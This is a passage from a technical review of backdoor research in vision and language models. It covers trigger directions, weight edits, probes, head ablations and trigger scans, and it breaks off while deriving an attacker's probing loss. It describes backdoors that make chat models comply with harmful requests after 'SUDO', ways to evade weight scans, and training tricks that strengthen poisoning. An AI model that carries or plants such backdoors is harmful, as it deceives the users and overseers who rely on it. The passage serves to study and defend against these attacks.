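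Subtraction worked better in a study of convolutional networks. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction from 100 image pairs and subtracted it at each of five depths. Subtracting at the best depth brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of clean accuracy in over half of their combinations of attack, dataset and network. The worst case was InputAware on a traffic-sign dataset, with 84.1% accuracy on triggered images and 97.5% on clean ones. Choosing the best depth for each case helped, and their directions, like the all-token version, had separate entries for each position in the image.

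### Removing the direction from the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also removed the direction permanently by editing the weights. An attention module or MLP adds $Wz$ to the residual stream, where $z$ is the component's intermediate activations and $W$ its output matrix. They replaced each $W$ with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^\top W,$$

where $r$ is the chosen direction, scaled to length one. The component's new output along $r$ is then

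$$r^\top W_{\text{new}}\,z = r^\top W z - (r^\top r)\,r^\top W z = 0,$$

because $r^\top r = 1$. If $r$ had length 2, $r^\top r$ would be 4, and the edit would reverse the signal and triple it instead of removing it.

They made the same change to the embedding layer, which turns patches into tokens. After that, no part of the model could write information about the image along $r$, at any layer or token. The table gives the average percentages for the same 33 models.

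| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

This is much stronger evidence that the models rely on the direction than the steering results are. It doesn't show that the direction contains everything the models encode about the trigger, because Karayalçin and colleagues didn't train new probes on the edited models. Accuracy on triggered images also stayed well below clean accuracy, which they attribute at least partly to the trigger distorting the image. The BadNet model for CIFAR-100 with a 5% poison rate fits that explanation. Its trigger is a small patch that hides little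 of the image, and after the edit the model's accuracy was 80.7% on triggered images and 81.8% on clean ones.

The exception is Blended on CIFAR-100, where the edit reduced ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9% at a 5% poison rate. Karayalçin and colleagues report that ASR fell below 5% for every other attack, so the average ASR of 15.9% over 13 models is possible only if the edit also largely failed on Blended at another poison rate. The edit may fail because the Hello Kitty picture looks different in each patch. The model may detect it with different features at different positions, and a single vector the size of one token's hidden state can't cover them all. But the same edit worked for Blended on CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

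Average clean accuracy drops only slightly, but accuracy on one class drops much more. The appendix lists what appears to be target-class recall, the share of genuine target-class images that the model still recognises. For CIFAR-100 at a 5% poison rate, the edit reduced it from 75% to 14% for WaNet, from 73% to 38% for BPP and from 90% to 0% for TrojanNN. The target class is one of a hundred, so losing it entirely lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

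TrojanNN's ASR of 0% after the edit is therefore limited evidence that the edit worked, because a model that never outputs the target class would also score 0%. But the edit did more than block that class, since 55.7% of the triggered images got their true label back. Recall probably fell because the trigger direction overlaps with features the model uses to recognise genuine members of the target class.

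### Patches, warps and the [CLS] token

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the steering test at every layer. For the fixed triggers (BadNet, TrojanNN and Blended), the all-token direction worked best in the earliest layers. They say this is because the model hasn't yet moved information between patches, so each part of the trigger is still at its own position, and the all-token vector has entries for every position.

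This early success reveals little about the backdoor. Blended replaces an image $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\tau$, where $\tau$ is the Hello Kitty picture and $\alpha$ is a small number. This changes the image by $\alpha(\tau - x)$, which averages to $\alpha(\tau - \bar{x})$ over many images with mean $\bar{x}$. Because the embedding layer is linear, steering with the average direction there is the same as adding a faint Hello Kitty to the image and subtracting a faint average image. An unpoisoned network would have the same kind of direction at that depth, though adding it wouldn't produce the attacker's label.

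WaNet's warp has no fixed equivalent, because it moves pixels a small distance and the change at each position depends on the image's edges and colours there. These changes mostly average out. For WaNet, BPP and InputAware, adding one fixed vector to all tokens in the early layers did not reach the attack success rate of the real trigger. A fixed vector can only match the trigger once the model has turned the differing pixel changes into a similar internal signal.

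The model determines the label from the [CLS] token, so steering this token at different layers shows when that signal reaches it. The token's starting vector is the same for every image, so its trigger direction starts at zero. Steering it generally had no effect in early layers, but the ASR then rose sharply within two or three layers. For SSBA, the rise began at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets, and the curves were similar at poison rates of 5% and 10%. The other attacks also had roughly the same profile across datasets.

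The signal reached [CLS] earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a slight warp or colour change in each token separately, while a fixed patch or picture requires detectors tied to particular positions. Their tests on two other vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed the same pattern for BadNet and WaNet. BadNet's direction worked over all tokens from the start but in [CLS] only in the final few layers. WaNet's worked over all tokens after a few layers and in [CLS] from about the middle. (Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so they used the average over all tokens instead.)

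Ahlers and colleagues also found that the best depth for repair in convolutional networks depended more on the attack than on the dataset or architecture. For WaNet, subtracting the direction worked poorly at the two earliest depths and best at the third. A defender who always inspects the same layer may therefore miss some attacks.

Late-layer steering results warrant more caution, because subtracting the direction there may stop the model from ever choosing the target class. The model would then classify many triggered images correctly. Karayalçin and colleagues raise this possibility, and the loss of target-class recall in their edited models makes it more plausible.

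### Probes at every layer of a language model

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained probes at every layer of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and tested three backdoors. The first made the model misclassify news articles when the prompt contained certain sentences. The second made it refuse ordinary requests that began with "Current year: 2024", and the third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". Each probe used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict whether the prompt contained the trigger.

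From layer 1 onwards, accuracy was between 90% and 100% for both models and all three backdoors. Attention heads must therefore have carried some trace of the trigger from near the start of the prompt to the last token by layer 1.

Yu and colleagues also tested each probe on layers it was not trained on. Probes trained on layer 3 or later were almost 100% accurate on adjacent layers. Some of this accuracy is expected because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring hidden states are similar. After layer 17, probes worked well across a block of layers, which suggests that the signal has the same pattern throughout the block.

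Yu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a refined backdoor signal that drives the output, but it may partly reflect the output itself. The last token's hidden state determines the first word of the response, so a late-layer probe on the refusal backdoor could be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Testing the same probe on untriggered requests that the model refuses anyway would help separate the two explanations.

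Neither type of probe is linear, so their scores don't show that the trigger is linearly decodable. One is a neural network with a hidden layer of 100 neurons. The other is a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which classifies a hidden state by its distance from stored training examples. Both can separate groups that no hyperplane separates. Yu and colleagues also report no probe scores for unpoisoned models, so we can't tell what poisoning added. Their steering tests, which use a vector built from selected attention heads, are better evidence for a linear signal.

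The small neural networks transferred between layers better than the support vector machines did. They may have learned a more general feature. A simpler possible explanation is that the norms of hidden states tend to grow with depth, and a classifier based on distances is sensitive to this change of scale even if the direction of the signal stays the same.

### How the direction relates to the attacker's output

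The direction that encodes a trigger can differ from the one that represents the behaviour the trigger causes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model answer in French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the direction that normally represents French. Linear probes for language still classify the triggered hidden state as English well into the later layers, so a defender who searches those layers for signs of French would miss the backdoor.

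*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that the trigger direction in a backdoored Qwen3-4B model overlapped substantially with directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. Removing only the trigger direction disabled a backdoor that changed the sentiment of responses, but it also made the model respond harmfully more often.

The two studies may be compatible. Kim and colleagues averaged hidden states over the tokens of the model's responses. A triggered response contains the attacker's output, so their direction captures both the presence of the trigger and how that output differs from a normal response. A direction computed from the prompt's tokens might overlap less with refusal.

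Their solution is to remove the trigger direction without changing what a component writes along the refusal directions. Let $b$ be the trigger direction and let the columns of $R$ be four perpendicular refusal directions of length one. They first take the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions, then edit each output matrix along that part only:

$$u = b - RR^\top b, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

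Since $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix's output has no component along $b$. Since $R^\top u = 0$, its output along the refusal directions is unchanged for a given input. Editing one layer changes the next layer's input, so they edit layers 12 to 34 in order and correct the remaining drift as they go. This defence had the lowest mean ASR of those they compared, with an ASR of 0% on attacks that insert malicious code, but it requires the defender to know the trigger.

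### Other triggers, same direction

Removing a known trigger may leave the rest of the backdoor in place. A backdoored model detects the trigger, then turns the resulting signal into the target label. If a defence breaks only the detection step, a different input that produces the same signal could still activate the backdoor.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests this idea on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. For each image, the researchers searched for an *alternative trigger*, a small pixel change that raised the target class's score and moved the hidden state along the trigger direction. With pixel changes of up to about 13% of the full range, the success rate was above 89% in 21 of 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack. The three exceptions were all Input-Aware backdoors, at 63% to 80%.

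The researchers then applied defences to backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, reduced the original triggers' ASR to between 9% and 21%, but alternative triggers still had an ASR of 74% to 87%. After NAD, which trains the model to imitate the internal attention maps of a clean one, the ASR was 8% to 10% for the original triggers and 63% to 85% for alternative ones. Fine-tuning on triggered images with their true labels also nearly eliminated the response to most original triggers, but alternative ones often still worked.

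A defence can therefore pass a test with the original trigger even though the model can still easily be made to predict the target class. It is less clear how much of that weakness comes from the backdoor, because ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to small, carefully chosen pixel changes, known as adversarial perturbations. The researchers show that the original triggers have no effect on unpoisoned networks, but they don't report how often their search succeeds on those networks. A search that ignored the trigger direction did at least as well as one that used it in all twelve ResNet-18 comparisons with the same limit on pixel changes.

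Moving along the direction isn't specific to the backdoor either. The researchers measured the direction just before the readout, where moving along it mainly raises the target class's score. They also define the backdoor region as every hidden state that the readout assigns to the target class, including those of genuine target-class images. An adversarial perturbation can move a hidden state into that region without using anything that poisoning added.

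Karayalçin and colleagues provide more specific evidence from earlier layers. They made small adversarial changes to clean images without aiming for a particular class or using the trigger direction. They measured the cosine similarity between the shift this caused in the [CLS] token and the trigger direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the BPP model for CIFAR-100 with a 10% poison rate, 1,327 of 3,200 altered images were classified as the backdoor's target class. At layer 6, the average similarity was 0.80 for these images and 0.23 for the rest. For WaNet, only 128 images reached the target class, and the corresponding averages were 0.68 and −0.13.

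These perturbations seem to have activated the backdoor's internal pathway without its trigger. The BadNet attack showed no such effect. At layer 6 the similarity was about 0.05 whether or not the image reached the target class, and it rose to only 0.29 at the last layer measured. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit on pixel changes, about 3% of the range, which is enough to imitate an almost invisible trigger but not a visible patch. Results also vary between models. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that the target class was among the least common results of such undirected changes in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

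If many inputs activate the same direction, a defender could in principle estimate it without recovering the attacker's exact trigger. Using alternative triggers to repair the model has worked poorly so far. When models backdoored with BadNets, WaNet and Blend were fine-tuned on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images with alternative triggers added, those triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Each alternative trigger fits a single image, so the models may have learned little that carries over to other images.

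Removing the direction from the weights might block more triggers, because it acts on the shared signal. But Karayalçin and colleagues tested the edited models only with the original triggers, so their 6.7% average doesn't show whether an alternative trigger could still activate the backdoor.

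## Which heads, layers and weights carry the backdoor

Adding or subtracting one vector can switch a backdoor on or off, but this doesn't show which parts of the network normally produce that signal. Researchers have looked for those parts by disabling components, copying activations between runs and freezing weights during training. Their results seem to conflict. One study identified MLPs in the first few layers, another identified MLPs about two thirds of the way up, and others identified small sets of attention heads. Some of the disagreement is because recognising the trigger and producing the attacker's output are separate steps, and the experiments test different ones.

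### MLPs, early and late

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) studies a three-layer toy transformer and the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The toy model learned to continue lists of positive or negative words with words of the same sentiment. Its trigger was a positive word that made it continue the list with negative words. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, a three-word trigger phrase appeared near the start and a highly toxic sentence came later.

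Their main method was *mean ablation*, which replaces a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. In the toy model, ablating any one of the three MLPs eliminated negative predictions on triggered inputs. The *logit lens*, which applies the model's readout to a single module's output to see which words it favours, showed differences between them. At the trigger word, the first MLP favoured only negative words and the third mostly negative ones, but the second favoured only positive words. The backdoor may need the second MLP only because the third relies on its output. The ablation results cover only triggered inputs, so they don't show whether the ablated model could still continue an ordinary negative list.

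For GPT-2 Medium, the attack success rate (ASR) was the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output on triggered prompts. The backdoor was weak, with an ASR of only 0.29 before ablation. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the attention module in any layer from 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or above, and ablating any module after layer 8 had little effect. Ablating either module in the first layer made the output incoherent. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12, barely below the 0.13 for layer 3 alone, so the two MLPs probably contribute to the same pathway.

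Lamparth and Reuel then tried to rebuild the backdoor. They replaced the two MLPs with simple linear maps of the form

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i^\top h)\,a_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are the main directions in which the original MLP's outputs vary and the $\sigma_i$ are adjustable weights. With two directions per MLP, the ASR rose from 0.12 to 0.19. In a GPT-2 Medium with no backdoor, the same kind of replacement raised it from 0.00 to 0.03, or to 0.06 when they also changed the trigger words' embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer. The embeddings seem to contribute, but an ASR of 0.06 is weak evidence that these parts are enough to produce a backdoor.

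Lamparth and Reuel got different results when they froze modules during fine-tuning. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 reduced the final ASR to 0.14. Freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 reduced it to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though ablating those layers in the finished model had almost no effect. Their explanation is that freezing changes what the rest of the network learns. The backdoor was also weak, so any restriction on training may have been enough to lower the ASR.

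*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found the important MLPs in much later layers. A LoRA adapter is a set of small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a model's frozen weights. The researchers ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered inputs and replaced the output of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. Doing this for the MLP's last matrix in layers 18 to 21 of 28 reduced the ASR from 73% (22 inputs) to 3% (one input). Doing it for the gate, an earlier MLP matrix, in layers 17 to 20 reduced the ASR to 10%.

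The researchers conclude that the last matrix has the strongest causal role, although fine-tuning had changed it less than the other MLP matrices. Their experiment is good evidence that the MLPs in those layers carry the backdoor, but it can't really show which matrix does. The last matrix's output is everything the MLP adds to the residual stream, so replacing that output removes the whole MLP's contribution. The result would be the same if all the poisoned changes were in the gate matrix.

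### Attention heads and the vector built from them

Yu and colleagues looked only at attention heads, in the same Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 models whose hidden states they had probed layer by layer. They first averaged each head's output at the prompt's last token over 96 triggered inputs. They then ran the model on a clean input $x$, replaced the output of head $j$ in layer $i$ with that average $\bar a_{ij}$, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output $y^*$ became:

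$$\mathrm{CIE}_{ij} = P\big(y^* \mid x,\; a_{ij} \leftarrow \bar a_{ij}\big)^{1/|y^*|} - P\big(y^* \mid x\big)^{1/|y^*|}.$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Taking the $|y^*|$-th root, where $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the output, gives an average probability per token, so long outputs don't score lower just because they are long. Averaging the effect over many clean inputs gives each head one score.

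Most heads scored close to zero. To test the ranking, Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered inputs. They also added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to form a *backdoor vector*:

$$V = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32} \bar a_{ij}.$$

They subtracted $V$ from the last token's hidden state on triggered inputs, or added it on clean ones, one layer at a time. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the layer that worked best in each case.

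| Model | Backdoor | No intervention | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted | Vector added to clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news label | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Wrong news label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
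| Qwen-2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

Ablating about 3% of heads reduced the attack success rate by over 90% in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2, although the paper's abstract states this result without that restriction. In Qwen, ablating 32 heads hardly affected the refusal backdoor.

In the Llama-2 refusal backdoor, inserting the triggered output of a single head in layer 30 raised the attacker's average token probability by about 0.2. Yet ablating the four highest-scoring heads together left the attack success rate at 100%. Several heads probably do the same job, so a head can score highly without being necessary.

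Attention weights alone are weaker evidence, because they show where a head gets its information but not whether the output depends on it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that heads in a backdoored BERT attend much more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, especially the 1% of heads where attention is most concentrated. Clean models don't show this difference.

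The backdoor vector is more specific than the ablation results suggest. Vectors built from 32 random heads produced an attack success rate of at most 6.7% on clean inputs and lowered the rate on triggered inputs by at most about 10 percentage points. The backdoor vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27. It therefore doesn't seem to produce the attacker's output directly, and later layers still have to turn its signal into words.

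But the vector is a sum of averages, unlike the trigger directions discussed so far, which are differences between triggered and clean inputs. Because it also contains whatever those heads normally contribute, subtracting it may remove useful information along with the backdoor.

### What the exact-match measure missed

A later replication of the refusal experiments suggests that this matters. For this backdoor, ASR was the share of triggered prompts on which the model produced one fixed sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." An answer that began "We are sorry" therefore counted as a successful repair, as did a wrong or garbled answer.

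The replication reproduced the original results fairly closely, then used a language model to label each answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. A check of 280 answers by hand put the labels' accuracy at about 95%. The stricter measure compares the share of good answers after the repair with the share the same model gives without the trigger:

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{good answers after the repair}}{\text{good answers without the trigger}}.$$

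Subtracting the vector from Qwen cut the behavioural attack success rate by 28%, to 72%, although the reduction had appeared to be 75%. Only 20.7% of the answers were good afterwards, compared with 73.8% without the trigger. For Llama-2, the reduction was 46% rather than the apparent 95%. Ablating heads in Llama-2 reduced the rate by 1% rather than the apparent 30%, because the model mostly replaced the fixed sentence with other refusals.

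The exact-match measure also led to the wrong choice of layer. By that measure, layer 20 was the best place to subtract the vector in Llama-2, but 69.5% of the resulting answers were the sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. The 46% figure comes from layer 11, so subtracting the vector at layer 20 restored hardly any useful answers.

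The stricter measure counts any wrong answer as a continued attack, even if the vector has damaged the model and the model is no longer following the backdoor. A behavioural ASR of 72% therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor still fires on 72% of prompts. The ablations did cause this kind of damage. On prompts without the trigger, both models gave fewer good answers as more heads were removed, and they began to refuse harmless requests. The replication covered only the refusal backdoor, so the vector's results on the other two backdoors may hold up better or worse.

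### Language-switching triggers

The backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies triggers planted during pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. It examines the GAPERON models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and whose developers planted harmless triggers for research. These models switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase.

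For comparison, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin phrases for each language, each with the same number of tokens as the real trigger. They copied activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured the change in the log probability of the first French or German token. Both phrases look odd, so oddness alone can't explain a difference between the two runs.

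The first experiment copied the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A single copy can carry the whole trigger phrase only after attention has combined its words at the last trigger token. In the 8B model, attention had done this within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, and in the 24B model within the first four to seven layers. The paper's full range is 7.5% to 25% of depth. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception, because its signal first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

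The attention heads with the largest effects were much later, mainly in the upper layers. Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten with the ten heads that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. The lists shared three to six heads, which gives a *Jaccard index* (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either list) of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected value for random lists is below 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the heads are not a product of the poisoning.

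Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components. This conclusion is convincing for how the backdoor produces its output, but less so for how the model recognises the trigger. Both head rankings measure how much a head raises the probability of a French or German word, so a head that helps the model write French is likely to rank highly in both, however the model recognised the Latin phrase.

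*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that the trigger's signal was orthogonal to the natural direction for French in the middle layers. This fits this reading, since the signal may travel separately at first and reach the language heads only near the end. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found a similar delay in other backdoored language models, where the predicted word emerged only in the last few layers for poisoned inputs but much earlier for clean ones.

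The ablation evidence that the shared heads matter comes mainly from German. Removing them raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by about 0.2 to 50 more than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and with ordinary German text. For French, removing them had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suspect that heavy training on French gave these models other ways to produce the same output. If so, how hard the same payload is to disable could vary between models, depending on their ordinary training data.

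### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the backdoored model. Khilar looked instead at what fine-tuning had changed in the weights. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and let $x_\ell[k]$ be the input that token $k$ typically produces at layer $\ell$. Khilar measured these inputs on the trusted base model, using five neutral sentence openings. The score of a token at a group of matrices $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is

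$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \big\lVert \Delta W^{M}_\ell\, x_\ell[k] \big\rVert, \qquad z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{\tau_\ell(k)}.$$

The first formula measures how strongly the weight change acts on the token. The second compares that with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ for clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Khilar used only the matrices that read from the residual stream, in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and ranked each token by its highest $z$. The output is the top-ranked token made up of at least three letters.

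In a test on three backdoors, the method recovered all three triggers with the comparison to clean models and none without it. Using each layer's typical inputs also matters, because by layer 8 a token's hidden state no longer looks like its embedding.

The 14 out of 14 successes came from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, with trigger phrases that Khilar had not used to design the scoring formula. Six 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models gave the same result, though they had learned the main task poorly. All these models are small, the task was synthetic, and 12.5% of the training examples carried the trigger. These results do not show whether the method works on large models or at a much lower poisoning rate.

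Khilar also tested attackers who restrict which layers can change. With layers 0 to 5 frozen during fine-tuning, the ASR was still 1.00. The trigger's rank fell into the thousands in layers 0 to 4, but the trigger still ranked first in layers 6 and 8, so the method recovered it in 12 of 14 models. The method recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases when the backdoor sat above the scanned layers and the frozen layers contained innocuous-looking changes. An attacker who penalised the score during training also defeated the method, without lowering ASR or clean accuracy. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, but another token had a higher maximum score overall.

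The backdoor survived almost intact without the scanned weight changes, so Khilar concludes that the scan finds a correlate of the trigger and not the mechanism. Other tests placed the behaviour in roughly the first eight layers, with redundancy among them. Restoring the original weights in any four neighbouring layers did not remove the backdoor, but it disappeared in three models once the bottom 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively had been restored. The scan skips the odd-numbered layers and the matrices that write to the residual stream, which probably explains why restoring only the scanned weights had so little effect.

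The recovered token is still useful for repair. Projecting it out of the weights in layers 0 to 5 reduced the average ASR across 17 models from 1.00 to 0.14, while one epoch of fine-tuning on clean data left it at 0.99. But the weight edit may work by preventing the model from processing the token properly, rather than by removing what the model learned about it. In a comparison on six backdoors, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well, with an average ASR of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the weight edit.

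### Components of a speech model

Speech language models make it easier to separate recognition from output because they are made of separate networks. An audio encoder turns sound into vectors, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, built such a system from the WavLM encoder, a small convolutional connector and TinyLlama with LoRA adapters. The trigger was a typewriter click. In one attack, it made the system transcribe any speech as a fixed malicious sentence, and in the other, label the speaker's emotion as angry.

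They then controlled which components were trained on poisoned data. Keeping it from any single component gave little protection, with an ASR between 84% and 99%. The next table shows the results of two other experiments. In the first, only one component trained on poisoned data while the other two stayed frozen in their clean state. In the second, they took one component from a fully poisoned system, froze it and trained the other two on clean data.

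| Component | Trained alone on poison: transcription | Trained alone on poison: emotion | Reused with clean training: transcription | Reused with clean training: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 17.2% |

(With all three components trained on poisoned data, the ASR was 99.2% for transcription and 93.7% for emotion.)

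The encoder could learn either backdoor on its own. The language model could not learn the transcription backdoor, probably because the frozen clean components passed on too little information about the click. In an unpoisoned system, adding the click hardly changed the encoder's output. But some information must have got through, because the language model partly learned the emotion backdoor. Some of the 17% to 19% for reused components on emotion (last column) may be ordinary errors, since even the clean system gets only about 60% of emotions right.

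Training the encoder on poisoned transcriptions lowered the average cosine similarity between its outputs for the same recording with and without the click from almost 1 to 0.62. For the other tasks, the similarity stayed between 0.77 and 0.87. Even so, the poisoned samples did not form the dominant cluster in the encoder's outputs. When the poisoned encoder was combined with a connector trained on clean data, the larger difference disappeared in the connector's output and the transcription backdoor failed completely. For emotion, the similarity after the connector was 0.93, and the backdoor partly survived.

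Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training removes an association when the malicious output clearly contradicts the correct one. For example, a fixed sentence is plainly the wrong transcription, but "angry" can be a plausible label for a fearful voice.

### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers looked. Yu and colleagues tested only attention heads, and only at the last token, so their ranking would omit an MLP that recognises a trigger word at the word's own position, even if that MLP were essential. Lamparth and Reuel tested MLPs and whole attention modules, so they could have missed a small group of important heads within a module. The two sets of results therefore contradict each other less directly than their main findings suggest.

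The result also depends on what replaces a component's output. Setting the output to zero can put the next layer in a state that never occurs in normal use, while an average keeps the output closer to its usual range. If the replacement is copied from another run, the result depends on which run is chosen. In the toy model, Lamparth and Reuel found that inserting activations from purely positive inputs disrupted the model too much to give a clear answer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* replaces trigger words with neutral ones instead of adding random noise, because noise can disrupt general functions unrelated to the trigger.

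The type of trigger affects how early the model can recognize it. A rare word is already distinctive in its embedding, whereas the model must use attention to combine the parts of a three-word phrase. A click can be recognized only if the encoder keeps the sound in its output. The payload affects the later steps. Switching to French can use heads the model already has for French, but the model has no ready-made way to output one arbitrary sentence. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, ablating the same number of heads left an ASR between 3.5% and 69.5%, depending on the backdoor. The three backdoors differ in both trigger and payload, so the experiments can't show which was responsible.

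The stage at which the backdoor is installed may also matter. A backdoor installed during pre-training forms alongside the language heads, while one installed during fine-tuning is added to a network that already works. None of the experiments covered here installs the same backdoor in the same model at both stages, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The evidence is clearest that a backdoor's location depends on which parameters were free to change. When Khilar froze the early layers, keeping the task and model the same, the trace moved to the next layers up with no loss of ASR. Khilar also reviews attacks that change other parts of the model. BadEdit, which edits weights directly, worked best in the middle layers of GPT2-XL, while TrojFM changed only the embeddings of the trigger tokens and reached an ASR above 93%. Finding a backdoor in one model's early MLPs is therefore a poor guide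 to where a different attacker would put it.

### What "stored in" can mean

If ablating a part breaks the backdoor, that part may store what the model learned from poisoning, or it may be an ordinary component that the backdoor depends on. The shared German heads in GAPERON are ordinary components, since removing them damages the model's German with or without the trigger. Ablation alone can't distinguish the two cases. For example, removing the readout breaks every backdoor because the model can't produce any output without it.

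A stricter test restores only the weights that poisoning changed and leaves the rest of the component intact. If the backdoor disappears while clean behaviour survives, those changes were necessary for the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues wrote a backdoor into seven neurons of an agent model's last MLP and changed nothing else, so restoring those neurons must remove it. Ablating an unedited earlier layer could also break the backdoor, because it depends on earlier layers to make the trigger readable. Ablation alone would therefore not show where the backdoor is stored here.

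Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more weights, and the same test may give several answers. In Khilar's models, no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, but a longer run of early layers was, so calling any one layer in that run the backdoor's location would be misleading. The weight trace is also an unreliable guide. One Qwen model lost its backdoor when Khilar retrained its early layers on clean data, yet the scan still ranked its trigger first.

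Moving the changed part into a clean model tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the backdoor. Fortier and colleagues ran a similar test with their reused encoder, but they trained the other components around it on clean data. Only the emotion backdoor carried over, and it was weaker. The encoder had stored a response to the click for both emotion and transcription, but the new system still turned that response into the attacker's output only for emotion.

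## Training a model to tell poisoned inputs from clean ones

A network can learn to recognise a trigger without learning to produce the attacker's output. An attacker who controls training can therefore add a *probing loss*, which trains the network to classify inputs as poisoned or clean while it learns its main task. Chen and colleagues tested this on text classifiers. The triggers became easier for a linear probe to detect, and at a poison rate of 1% the attacks succeeded far more often. The experiments don't establish that the first change caused the second, largely because training with the probing loss also exposed the network to many more triggered sentences.

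### A second head on the same network

Each classifier consists of a *backbone*, a transformer such as BERT that turns a sentence into a final hidden state $h$, and a *head* that turns $h$ into a label. In the code for the paper, published by THUNLP (2021), the language-processing group at Tsinghua University, the head is a single linear layer that reads the [CLS] token. For the probing loss, Chen and colleagues attached another head to the same backbone, which predicts whether the sentence contains the trigger. The total loss is

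$$L = L_B + L_P.$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary backdoor loss, and $L_P$ is the cross-entropy of the new head on a separate *probing set*, where each sentence is labeled only as triggered or clean. Chen and colleagues alternated between the two tasks in every epoch. The finished classifier doesn't need the new head, so the attacker can leave it out of the published model.

The gradient shows what this loss asks of the backbone. Suppose the new head is also linear, with weights $v$. Let $p$ be its estimated probability that a sentence contains the trigger, and let $z$ be 1 for a triggered sentence and 0 for a clean one. Then

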